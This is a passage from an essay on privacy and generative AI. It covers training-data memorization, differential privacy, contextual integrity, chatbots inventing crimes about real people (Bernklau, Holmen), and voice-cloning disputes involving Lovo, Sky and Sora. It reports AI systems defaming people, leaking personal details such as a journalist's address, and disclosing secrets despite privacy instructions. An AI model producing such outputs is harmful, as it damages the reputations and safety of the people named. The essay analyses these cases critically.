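The consent test gives the same result, because Peter accepted publication for only one purpose. Under the harm test, the result depends on what the stranger does. If the stranger never rings, Peter has at most been put at risk. Tramèr and colleagues mention a reported case with a clearer loss. A programmer accidentally published the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A coding assistant trained on the code memorized the key, and another user withdrew money from the wallet.

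What a person can object to depends partly on whether the model memorized a detail or guessed it. If a chatbot guesses Peter's email address from his name and employer, a stranger who asks for it still gets the address, but training on Peter's page may have contributed nothing. In that case, Peter can object to the answer, but it gives him no separate complaint about the training.

### Text meant for the public

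Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. They start from the standard that, to preserve privacy, a model must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. Developers often try to protect people by deleting private details before training, but this works for a credit card number in the usual format and not for most secrets.

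In one example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob later tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages from the training data would leave the news in Bob's messages, including a question about custody of her children that reveals the divorce without mentioning it. The number of people who discuss something also doesn't show whether it is private. For example, about 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked records of shell companies, for a year before publishing anything.

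Training only on web pages doesn't solve the problem because, as the team writes, "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". People post leaked emails, copies of private conversations, and home addresses of people they want to intimidate. The team also doubts that consent could help, because even experts only partly understand the risks of memorization, and private information shared by several people, such as a group photograph, needs everyone's agreement.

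It is unclear whose intention should count under their rule. Someone who posts an enemy's address means it for the public. Excluding the address requires taking the enemy's wishes into account too, and the rule then starts to require consent from everyone a text mentions, which would rule out much journalism and history. The rule might also produce worse models. Tramèr and colleagues say the value of training on web data currently seems to come mostly from enormous, uncurated collections, though they leave open whether carefully chosen sources could offer similar benefits.

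Brown and colleagues also observe that people can protect secrets without forgetting them, by judging when to mention them. If a model could do this as well as a discreet person, there would be less reason to keep sensitive text out of its training data, at least to prevent disclosure. In 2022, Brown and colleagues could reasonably assume that models were far from able to do this.

Benchmarks have since tested how well models handle private information in context. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested models on summarising meetings, or listing tasks from them, when some participants had discussed a secret about a colleague before that colleague joined. Despite instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 disclosed the secret in 39% of cases and ChatGPT in 57%, though both models are now old. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), models and people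 rated how private various texts were and gave similar average ratings, 2.6 and 2.4 respectively. But similar averages can hide disagreement about individual texts, and recognising that a text is private is easier than leaving the right part out of a summary.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach and does not require anyone to identify the secrets. It limits how much any single record in the training data can affect the finished model. A record might be a document or everything one user has written. A training method A satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

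Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in S. The number ε is zero or more, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee.

Suppose D contains the report with Peter's number, D′ does not, and S is the set of models that would give his number to a stranger. Without the report, a model might still produce the number by chance, say with a probability of one in a million. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the report can raise that probability to at most 1.105 in a million. If ε is 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the limit is nearly 3 in 1,000. A common variant adds a small δ to the right side of the inequality.

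Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training, which makes models less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues compare results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best model without privacy protection identified at least 86.7% of pictures correctly, while one trained from scratch with a fairly weak guarantee (ε = 8) identified about 39%. But a model first trained without protection on four billion web images, and then with protection on ImageNet, reached 86.8% with a stronger guarantee (ε = 1).

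Researchers have therefore favoured training on web data first and applying differential privacy only to a later, sensitive dataset. Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the result private. In their example, a company trains GPT-2 further on customers' messages with a very strict privacy guarantee and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A user named Peter then sees it complete his own phone number. The company replies that the guarantee is intact, which is true, but the guarantee doesn't cover the web data his number came from. The company is invented, but GPT-2 really could produce his number.

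The company could also blame whoever published the number. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because a model can spread information much further than the original page. They compare this to gathering a victim's personal details and posting them in one place, which is harmful even if each detail was already public. They call this a subjective moral argument. The comparison is fair about the effect on the victim, but the person who posts the details means to hurt someone and the company does not. The company is therefore less to blame, though it may still breach a duty to Peter.

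Extending the guarantee to all the web data would protect Peter better, but it would still not account for context, because nothing in the inequality represents the sender, the recipient or the transmission principle. A strict guarantee would make the model equally unlikely to reveal his number to a stalker and to an engineer with a question about his report. The guarantee also weakens as more records contain the same secret. If ε is 1 for one record and ten records contain Peter's number, the factor for all ten is e^10, or about 22,000, and the limit in the example rises to about 2%. If each record is everything one user has written, removing Alice's record still leaves what Bob wrote about her divorce. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as "context independent". Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is better than training without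 it, but they do not accept that it preserves privacy in their sense.

### A model that repeats nothing

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) give reasons to think that a model may wrong someone even if it repeats no personal details. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Less than 8% dealt with other risks, such as software agents that pass on users' data or models that infer or gather facts about people.

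A model can infer someone's location from an apparently anonymous photograph without having memorized anything about that person. It can also find personal details by searching the web. Mireshghallah and Li show a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites use a pet's name as the answer to a security question, so the name could help a thief take over an account. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also studies the danger of gathering scattered public information into a profile.

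The same goes for pictures. Nasr and colleagues obtained a new, recognisable image of Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion that did not closely match any training picture. Under their definition it was not memorized, though they note that new images of real people could still harm privacy. A company can wrong someone even if every output is new. Nissenbaum's argument about inferred heart disease also applies here.

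These examples show that a model can wrong someone without repeating training data, but not that training wronged that person. The cat's owner might not have been in the training data, and may have a complaint only about the search. Someone who thinks that training wronged her needs another argument, such as that a company broke a promise about how it would use her data, or that she did not consent.

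Mireshghallah and Li also describe how weak that consent can be. In 2025, OpenAI's terms said the company might still train on a whole conversation if a user who had opted out of training clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because she liked a recipe has hardly agreed to that. Under the consent test, training on the conversation wrongs her even if the model never repeats any of it.

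Repeating a memorized detail does not always wrong someone. For example, a model that memorizes a company's switchboard number and gives it to a customer is sharing the number with someone it was meant for.

### What computer scientists leave out

Carlini and colleagues call the release of Peter's details a violation of contextual integrity because the model used them outside their intended context. That is a reasonable first step, but the theory also requires a normative evaluation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models often adopts the theory's vocabulary but omits this evaluation. Of the nine works they examined, including the benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, seven described flows with all five parameters, but none tested them against real privacy norms or mentioned the evaluation.

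Several of the works treated laws or survey answers as norms, although contextual integrity distinguishes norms from both. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. A benchmark built this way can reward a model for approving a lawful but objectionable flow, or for refusing a new one that would do a lot of good. The scores may also be unreliable, because models can change their answers when researchers reword a question or reorder the options. None of the nine works controlled for either.

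Benchmark designers do need some answer key. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend deliberation among researchers, officials and industry, which is slow and may not end in agreement. They accept that the existing work is useful, but want researchers to stop claiming that it measures privacy as contextual integrity defines it.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to methods for protecting what people type into chatbots, in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. Of the 31 papers they reviewed, over three quarters proposed a general-purpose method, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also general-purpose. They call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" in this field, because attempts to build it into software usually fix the norms in advance and often just delete sensitive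 words. They recommend separate systems for separate uses, such as a chatbot only for health questions, so that developers at least know the context.

The paper does not discuss training data, but the problem is probably worse with it. A general model learns from medical forums, technical reports and family blogs together, and may repeat a detail from any of them in any conversation. Separate chatbots would help only if developers also separated the training data or controlled which details each chatbot could repeat.

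The missing evaluation is straightforward for Peter's number. A stranger gains little from the chatbot's answer if the page is still online, while Peter loses some control over who calls him and why. Technical authors publish contact details so that readers can ask questions, and they will be less willing to do so if chatbots give the details to everyone. The evaluation therefore counts against the company. It might favor the company if the caller had found a dangerous fault in Peter's software and the original page had disappeared, because the chatbot's answer would then serve the purpose for which he published the number.

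## False stories a chatbot builds from true facts about a person

The phone number that GPT-2 reproduced was correct, but Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gave a false description of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it presented his culture blog. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and exploited grieving women as a mortician. Bernklau had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, and heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the crimes were those of defendants he had written about.

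Copilot also supplied Bernklau's address, phone number and a route to his home, Futurism reports. In a television report on the video platform alugha, he reads out a later answer that described it as unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to act because no real person had made the accusations, according to OSNews' *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A data protection officer then contacted Microsoft, and the entries disappeared for the time being. The public record seems to end there, without a court ruling.

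Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. In a complaint filed for him with Norway's data protection authority, noyb (2025) calls the story completely false. But Holmen does come from Trondheim, where the story is set, and he does have three sons, with an age gap similar to the one in the story.

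Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template answer. OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to web search, and noyb acknowledges in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the chatbot no longer calls him a murderer. DLN News (2025) reports that a few further searches for his name still produced other made-up claims. noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct false personal data.

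The complaint is still pending. noyb lists the Irish Data Protection Commission as the lead authority and records no progress since June 2025. An earlier complaint, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, also went to Ireland. In that case OpenAI said it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it.

### How a reporter becomes the culprit

Bernklau's court reports show how next-word prediction can turn accurate text into a false accusation. A report has his byline at the top, followed by several hundred words about abuse or fraud. German newspapers usually withhold or shorten defendants' names, so his may be the only full name on the page. Training on many such reports makes words about crime more probable in text that contains his name.

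The model has also learned from other texts that when a passage introduces someone by name and then mentions a criminal trial, that person is usually the accused. If a reply starts with "Martin Bernklau is", the first pattern makes a courtroom likely and the second makes him a likely defendant. Suppose the model has a 0.3 probability of continuing with a criminal case and, once it has done so, a 0.5 probability of making him the defendant. About 15 in every 100 answers will then accuse him. An early mistake tends to lead to others, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next. After "was accused of", a conviction and a prison sentence are likely continuations.

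Copilot also searches the web, so the articles may have reached the model when Bernklau asked his question. The same confusion of roles can happen either way, but if the articles came only from the search, training on them contributed nothing to the accusation.

Other cases follow this pattern. A Yam News survey (2026) of five disputes includes that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal. ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had gone to prison for taking part in the bribery. James Keene, whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, befriended Larry Hall in prison for the FBI. Hall, a convicted kidnapper, is serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence.

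It is less clear where the true details about Holmen came from. About 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim, and perhaps 2% or 3% of Norwegian men have exactly three children, all sons. These details would therefore fit about one Norwegian man in a thousand, which suggests that ChatGPT had some information about Holmen. But many people look themselves up on ChatGPT, and only those with a startling result complain, so the match could be a coincidence.

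His earlier prompts are another possible source of the story. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and that other accounts could reproduce the story, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that noyb has not shared evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, though OpenAI may have changed the model by then.

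### Whether a falsehood can break an information norm

The philosopher Martijn Blaauw holds that privacy concerns only facts, since nobody can reveal something that isn't true. On his view, Bernklau and Holmen can complain of defamation, the publication of damaging falsehoods, but they have not lost any privacy. Contextual integrity would then not apply to the accusations.

Lundgren (2025) takes up this question for fabricated media in *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?* The answer usually depends on how one defines the right to privacy. If losing privacy means that someone comes to know a fact about you, falsehoods cannot cause a loss of privacy. Lundgren therefore argues from premises that people must accept however they define the right, so that the choice of definition does not settle the question. In earlier work on the concept of information, he argued that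 judging whether something is information is separate from judging its truth. For example, a reader of ChatGPT's answer can tell that it concerns Holmen, his children and a conviction without knowing whether any of it happened.

The case of the patient with epilepsy is a reason to include at least some falsehoods. Suppose her diagnosis was a mistake that nobody ever discovers. The clerk still breaches medical confidentiality by copying the letter, and the patient still loses her job. She has the same complaint as a patient whose diagnosis was correct. All five parameters can describe the copying, and the norm covers diagnoses whether or not they are correct. The basic tenets of the theory, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set them out, don't require the information to be true.

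Data protection law covers false information about a person as well as true information. It requires personal data to be kept accurate, which would make no sense if only true data counted as personal. Ruschemeier, in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, writes that both correct and incorrect information can violate people's privacy. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'?*, argues that the English tort of misuse of private information can cover false text.

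But the clerk moved the mistaken diagnosis out of the medical setting it came from. Holmen's invented murder conviction came from no setting, so there are no norms of origin to apply. *Privacy Things* (2018) would include it anyway, arguing that if John's honesty is a private matter, even a false statement that he is dishonest falls within his privacy. That shows that a falsehood can be about something private, but not that whoever invents one has taken information out of its proper setting.

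Perhaps the information that flowed was the true details. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* recalls Nissenbaum's early observation that "worthless bits of information" can become valuable once someone assembles them. Holmen's town and the number of his sons are such bits, and nobody minds that his neighbours know them. In the story, they identify him and make the murders more believable. A colleague who knows that he has three sons in Trondheim would find that part correct and might believe the rest. Holmen told the BBC that some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

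This explains only part of his complaint. Holmen would have had little to object to if ChatGPT had kept the true details but replaced the murders with a cycling prize. Without the details, he would have had nearly the same complaint about the murders, because the answer would still have named him. The details make the wrong worse, but they are not the main wrong. If ChatGPT guessed them, then they, like the murders, did not flow from any source.

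The argument works better for Bernklau's address and phone number, which were real and which the chatbot gave to anyone who asked about him. Releasing them may be a breach by itself, like giving out Peter's number. They could also lead a vigilante to his door when they appear alongside an accusation of child abuse.

A better answer treats accuracy as a transmission principle. In many settings, people may pass on damaging information only if they have taken care to get it right. We expect a newspaper to check that a conviction happened before reporting it, and American credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A company breaks this condition if its chatbot tells people, without any check, that a named man murdered his children. The norm gives him a claim against the company, which he could waive, as he would by agreeing to appear as the killer in a friend's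 crime novel. The evaluation does not excuse the company, because a false conviction is useless to anyone who wants to know who Holmen is. Bernklau's case also harms open justice, since fewer people will report on trials if chatbots confuse them with the defendants.

This account could be criticized for turning defamation into a violation of privacy, but it makes the two overlap only for types of information that a context's norms already govern, such as convictions, illnesses and debts. A chatbot that invents a man's opinion of a film may embarrass him without breaking any of those norms.

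*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) says that contextual integrity excludes information inferred from other data, which might mean it covers neither story. But Nissenbaum herself applies medical norms to heart disease predicted from step counts. If those norms apply to a correct inference, they should also apply to a wrong one.

### What counts as harm in court

A court applying the harm test asks what the claimant has lost. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that American courts recognise too few losses. They sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include losing control over one's data and having one's expectations about it thwarted.

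Bernklau and Holmen suffered at least two of the seven harms, distress and loss of control. Both were distressed, with Bernklau calling the answers a serious violation of his human dignity, and neither could correct the answers himself. Their reputations were harmed only if other people saw and believed the stories. But if every loss of control counts as a harm, almost no breach of a claim is harmless, which is the same problem as in the example of the stranger in the kitchen.

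The US Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and put an alert in the file of anyone whose name matched. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing his alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of these people but not on the other 6,332.

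The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages for TransUnion's failure to keep their files accurate. It compared an unsent file to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send the file later could support a request for an order to prevent this, but could not by itself support damages. Citron and Solove criticised the decision in a separate essay, arguing that the Court had overridden Congress's choice to let people with unsent files sue.

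A falsehood that a model would produce if asked resembles an unsent file, but there are differences.

| | False alert in a credit file | False story a model would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks | A written entry under the person's name | A tendency in the weights, with no written story |
| When someone asks | The same alert each time | A varying answer, which may be harmless |
| How the company can find it | By looking up the file | By asking the model, perhaps many times |
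| How the company can stop it | By deleting the entry | By blocking the name, adding a search tool or adjusting the model |

A falsehood that appears in only some of the model's answers can still do harm. If 2% of answers about a man call him a murderer and 50 people ask about him separately, the chance that at least one of them reads the accusation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A letter in a desk drawer is a poor comparison for either kind of falsehood, because the writer has to decide to send the letter, whereas a business could order a credit report and anyone with an account can question a chatbot.

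Finding out what a model might produce is also harder. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from the Netherlands by someone who wanted a copy of all their personal data in OpenAI's training material. OpenAI replied that it had no index of the people in that material. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person, and its search for the complainant's identifier found nothing. Even a complete list of mentions would not have helped Holmen, because it would not show which false sentences the model might produce.

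Holmen and Bernklau looked themselves up, so they are the only known readers of the original answers. Defamation normally requires that someone else receives the statement. Accordingly, noyb says in its complaint that the story could harm Holmen if it spread in his community. The two men's position is close to that of the 6,332, except that they know about the falsehood. The Supreme Court left open whether knowing about such a risk could itself cause an injury that counts. noyb argues that this question need not arise under European law, because the GDPR covers false data whether or not a company shares it.

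In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist read a falsehood about someone else. Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group while serving as its treasurer. Walters had never been treasurer, and the suit contained no such accusation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Riehl had not believed the answer, and the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also held that Walters had not shown negligence or any damage.

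That ruling makes sense for a journalist who has the lawsuit in front of him, but it is less persuasive for an employer who asks about a job applicant and has nothing to check the answer against. Even after reading a general warning that chatbots make mistakes, the employer can't tell which sentence is false. According to the forum post *The German Court Ruling That Proves Google Is Responsible*, a German court held in 2026 that AI Overviews are Google's own statements and that users do not have to verify them.

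Later American suits have not yet settled who is liable. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over chatbot answers that placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias and false answers. He then sued Google over answers that accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case thrown out. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual theory for proving this, which uses the chatbot's own statements as evidence against its maker. Such evidence would need independent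 support, since a chatbot can also invent stories about its maker.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims a more conventional loss. It says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and it puts its damage in 2024 at $24.7 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the Overview was defamatory.

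Keene's suit concerns what Google did after learning of the error. A federal judge allowed part of the suit to proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October. He alleges that the false statements continued long after he reported them to Google. If so, Google's position resembles LAION's after the request about Lapine's photographs. A company can hardly foresee every false sentence its model might produce, but it has much less excuse for repeating one the victim has reported.

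### Consent to training

Even if Microsoft had asked Bernklau for permission to train on his court reports and he had agreed, he would have had the same complaint about Copilot's answer. He would have agreed to the use of accurate articles, and he looked himself up because he wanted people to find his work.

Refusing would not have protected him reliably either. In the Dutch case, OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. Like Meta's objection form, this promise leaves existing models unchanged and may not cover what other people have written about the person. A model with less information about someone may also guess at what is missing.

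The consent test takes no account of the difference between Bernklau's accurate trial reports and Copilot's false answer. A defender of the test can apply it to the output, since neither man agreed to let a chatbot call him a criminal. But Bernklau did not need the defendants' consent to report on their trials.

Consent is more useful for choosing a remedy. Blocking a name stops the false story, but it also removes the person from the chatbot's answers. Holmen, a private man, might welcome that, whereas Bernklau wanted readers for his blog. The company should ask each of them what he prefers.

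## Imitated voices and likenesses: Lovo, Sky and Sora

Bernklau and Holmen had no agreement with the companies whose chatbots accused them of crimes. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, say they did have one with Lovo, which sold computer-generated narration, and that Lovo broke it by selling copies of their voices. Lovo had their recordings, and its product sounded like them. Scarlett Johansson made a similar complaint about Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, although OpenAI said it had recorded a different actress. Users of OpenAI's video app Sora could also make videos of dead people, who can neither agree nor refuse.

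### What Lovo promised

Judge Oetken (2025), in his *Opinion and Order*, sets out the actors' account, which he had to presume true because Lovo was asking him to dismiss the suit before trial. In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, offered Lehrman a recording job. The user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as a Lovo employee, told Lehrman that the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that nobody would use the scripts for anything else and confirmation that nobody would rearrange and repurpose them. He delivered the files only after getting both, and Lovo paid him $1,200.

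Sage had received a similar offer in October 2019 from an account that she says belonged to one of Lovo's founders. He described the job as recording test scripts for radio advertisements, and said that only people inside the company would hear the recordings. She earned $400.

In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a synthetic narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played Sage's real and synthetic voices side by side to investors. The company confirmed that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, but called this "fully permissioned". It said sales had been negligible and that it had withdrawn the characters, though the actors dispute the withdrawal.

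When Lovo used the recordings to build its software, four of the five parameters matched what the actors had agreed to. The actors were the subjects and the senders, Lovo was the recipient, and the information was recordings of their voices. Lovo broke only the transmission principle, by using the recordings for a commercial product. Selling the voices then added new recipients. With Foresight, it was debatable whether a purpose counts as a condition on the flow, and what the purpose was. Here the actors asked for the condition, and Lovo's agents accepted it in writing.

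The customs of the trade also support the actors. Voice actors charge according to use, and Fiverr sold commercial and broadcast rights as extras, which Lovo admits it did not buy. The cloning is therefore wrong under both contextual integrity and the consent test, for much the same reason. The evaluation does not justify it either, since Lovo could have told actors what it was making and paid those who accepted. The complaint clearly belongs to Lehrman and Sage, because Lovo made the promises to them and either of them could have released it.

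Without the written messages, the case would be harder. Fiverr's standard terms let a buyer use a voice-over forever and for any purpose except advertising, and Lovo argued that this covered training. The actors say they didn't know at the time what speech synthesis was. If they had accepted only the standard terms, their agreement would still be invalid under a strict consent test, because they didn't know in substance what the use would be, but under a laxer test the words "any purpose" would be enough.

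In *Reframing Deepfakes*, the legal scholar Rothman (2026) calls a deepfake "deceptively-authorized" when someone agrees to one recording and a company treats this as permission for another use that the person never knowingly approved. She discusses Lovo as an example and warns that anyone who accepts a platform's terms without reading them runs the same risk.

The harm test has trouble explaining why the actors' lost bookings wrong them. Rothman argues that performers have to tolerate some competition from synthetic voices, just as actors had to tolerate reality television. A company could build a narrator from the voices of willing, well-paid actors and take the same bookings from Lehrman. Like the baker who opens a better shop, it would harm him without wronging him. Lovo's competition is unfair because it used his own recordings against the terms on which he supplied them, so the harm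 test can't explain the wrong without appealing to the promise.

### The ruling of July 2025

Oetken let some of the actors' claims proceed and dismissed others.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly set binding limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | The ban on commercial use of a person's voice without written consent covers digital copies |
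| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly promised subscribers commercial rights that it could not give |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's actual recording | Survived | Lovo had no licence to promote itself with the recording |
| Copyright, for training | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Failed | Copyright in a recording does not stop others from imitating its sound |
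| Contributory copyright infringement | Failed | The actors identified no subscriber who had copied the original recordings |
| Trademark law, for false association | Failed | The voices were the service the actors sold and did not work as a brand |
| Trademark law, for false advertising | Failed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones, and false claims about licences fall outside this law |
| Fraud | Failed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
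| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims |

The two actors lost most of their copyright and trademark claims because those laws protect particular recordings and brands. The Civil Rights Law protects a person's identity, so it did not matter that Lovo had given the voices invented names. Lovo also argued that the actors had sued after that law's one-year deadline. Oetken declined to dismiss the claim on that ground, because republishing material restarts the one-year period and Lovo's software kept producing new clips in the same voices.

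The judge also measured loss differently for the fraud and consumer protection claims. New York compensates fraud victims only for what they lost, not for what they might have earned, and Lovo had paid the agreed price. Under consumer protection law, however, diverted customers counted as an injury. So whether Lovo harmed the actors depends partly on whether one compares their position with no deal or with a deal that Lovo kept.

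The claim about training failed only because the actors alleged that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny", the company's voice generator, but did not explain even roughly how training works. Oetken thought this might be easy to fix. He also accepted that the messages plausibly ruled out training, since building a commercial AI model is plainly not part of recording test scripts for radio advertisements. A developer can therefore break a promise during training, even if the finished model never produces a recognisable voice.

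The court has not decided whether Lovo did so. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, records that the actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called the actors' explanation of training a "word salad". Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of $245,224 and that Oetken paused the case before a hearing due on 16 June.

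### A voice like Scarlett Johansson's

Johansson had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT, and she declined. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of the chatbot using the voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said in a statement that her closest friends could not tell the voice from her own, and that Altman had asked her to reconsider two days before the demonstration.

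OpenAI withdrew Sky within days. The company said the voice belonged to another professional actress, speaking in her natural voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress said through her agent that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

If that account is right, OpenAI got the recordings from the other actress with her agreement and got nothing from Johansson. Training on them would then have wronged nobody, and a theory of information flow seems to have nothing to assess. *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, a philosophy paper, argues similarly that someone can imitate an already public likeness without intruding on the person's private life. It rejects the objection that a convincing fake can feel just as invasive as a real intrusion. An unflattering film biography can feel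 invasive too, it argues, and a rule based on such feelings would condemn a lot of legitimate art and journalism.

The paper favors the view that people own their likenesses, so using one without permission is a kind of theft. This view works for a deepfake of Johansson's face, but the actress who recorded Sky presumably owns her voice too. When NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses, Johansson's voice was closer to it than 98% of the others. But the researchers' software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even closer. If sounding like someone is theft, the actress who recorded Sky may need permission from several other actresses to do voice work.

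Oetken gave a similar reason for refusing to treat the Lovo actors' voices as trademarks. If Lehrman's voice were a trademark, he reasoned, Lehrman could sue a new voice actor whose natural voice happened to sound like his, because trademark law does not require any intention to copy. People can also sell trademark rights. In one case, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to a society, which stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

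American courts have protected celebrities against deliberate imitation. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Midler sued and won on appeal in 1988. Ford's commercial didn't contain a recording of her either, but it used her identity to sell cars. Oetken makes the same distinction between pretending to be a famous person and working in the same trade while happening to resemble one.

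The evidence about the casting suggests that Sky is unlike Midler's case, because OpenAI chose the actress before it approached Johansson. Altman's post is more troubling, because even a company that cast a voice innocently can later promote it by hinting at someone else. If the post led people to think that Johansson had taken part, it gave them false information about her, and accuracy can be a transmission principle, as it was for Holmen's invented conviction. A company is also normally expected to have a performer's agreement before suggesting that she works for it. On this view, contextual integrity supports a complaint by Johansson about the promotion but not about the training.

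It would apply much less to an imitation that everyone knew was an imitation. Someone who still thinks a labelled imitation would wrong her needs another reason, such as a person's authority over her own image.

Johansson's refusal does not settle the matter under the consent test. She was entitled to keep her recordings out of the product and to deny that she endorsed it, but not to decide whether another woman could sell her own natural voice. The harm test does not help much either, because a popular voice that sounds like Johansson's could reduce the value of hers just as much whether OpenAI had copied her or had found a similar voice by chance.

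The former radio host David Greene has sued Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the suit would fail even if its allegations were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). If Google used Greene's recordings, he has a complaint like Lehrman's, but if it used the actor's, he has to rely on the voice's resemblance to his own and on what Google intended.

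A developer can also do the reverse and use someone's recordings to make a product that sounds nothing like them. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) describes lawsuits by book narrators and others who allege that the two companies used their voices to develop AI systems. A complaint about such use need not depend on resemblance. The consent test can support the complaint if the narrators had a claim to be asked. Under contextual integrity, they would need to show that their recordings came with conditions that rule out training, as Lehrman's did. The harm test would give little reason to object to the use of any one narrator's recordings.

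### The dead in Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. Living people could appear in the app's videos by recording their face and voice for a "cameo" and choosing who could use it. OpenAI did not require consent for historical figures, so users could depict dead people without asking anyone.

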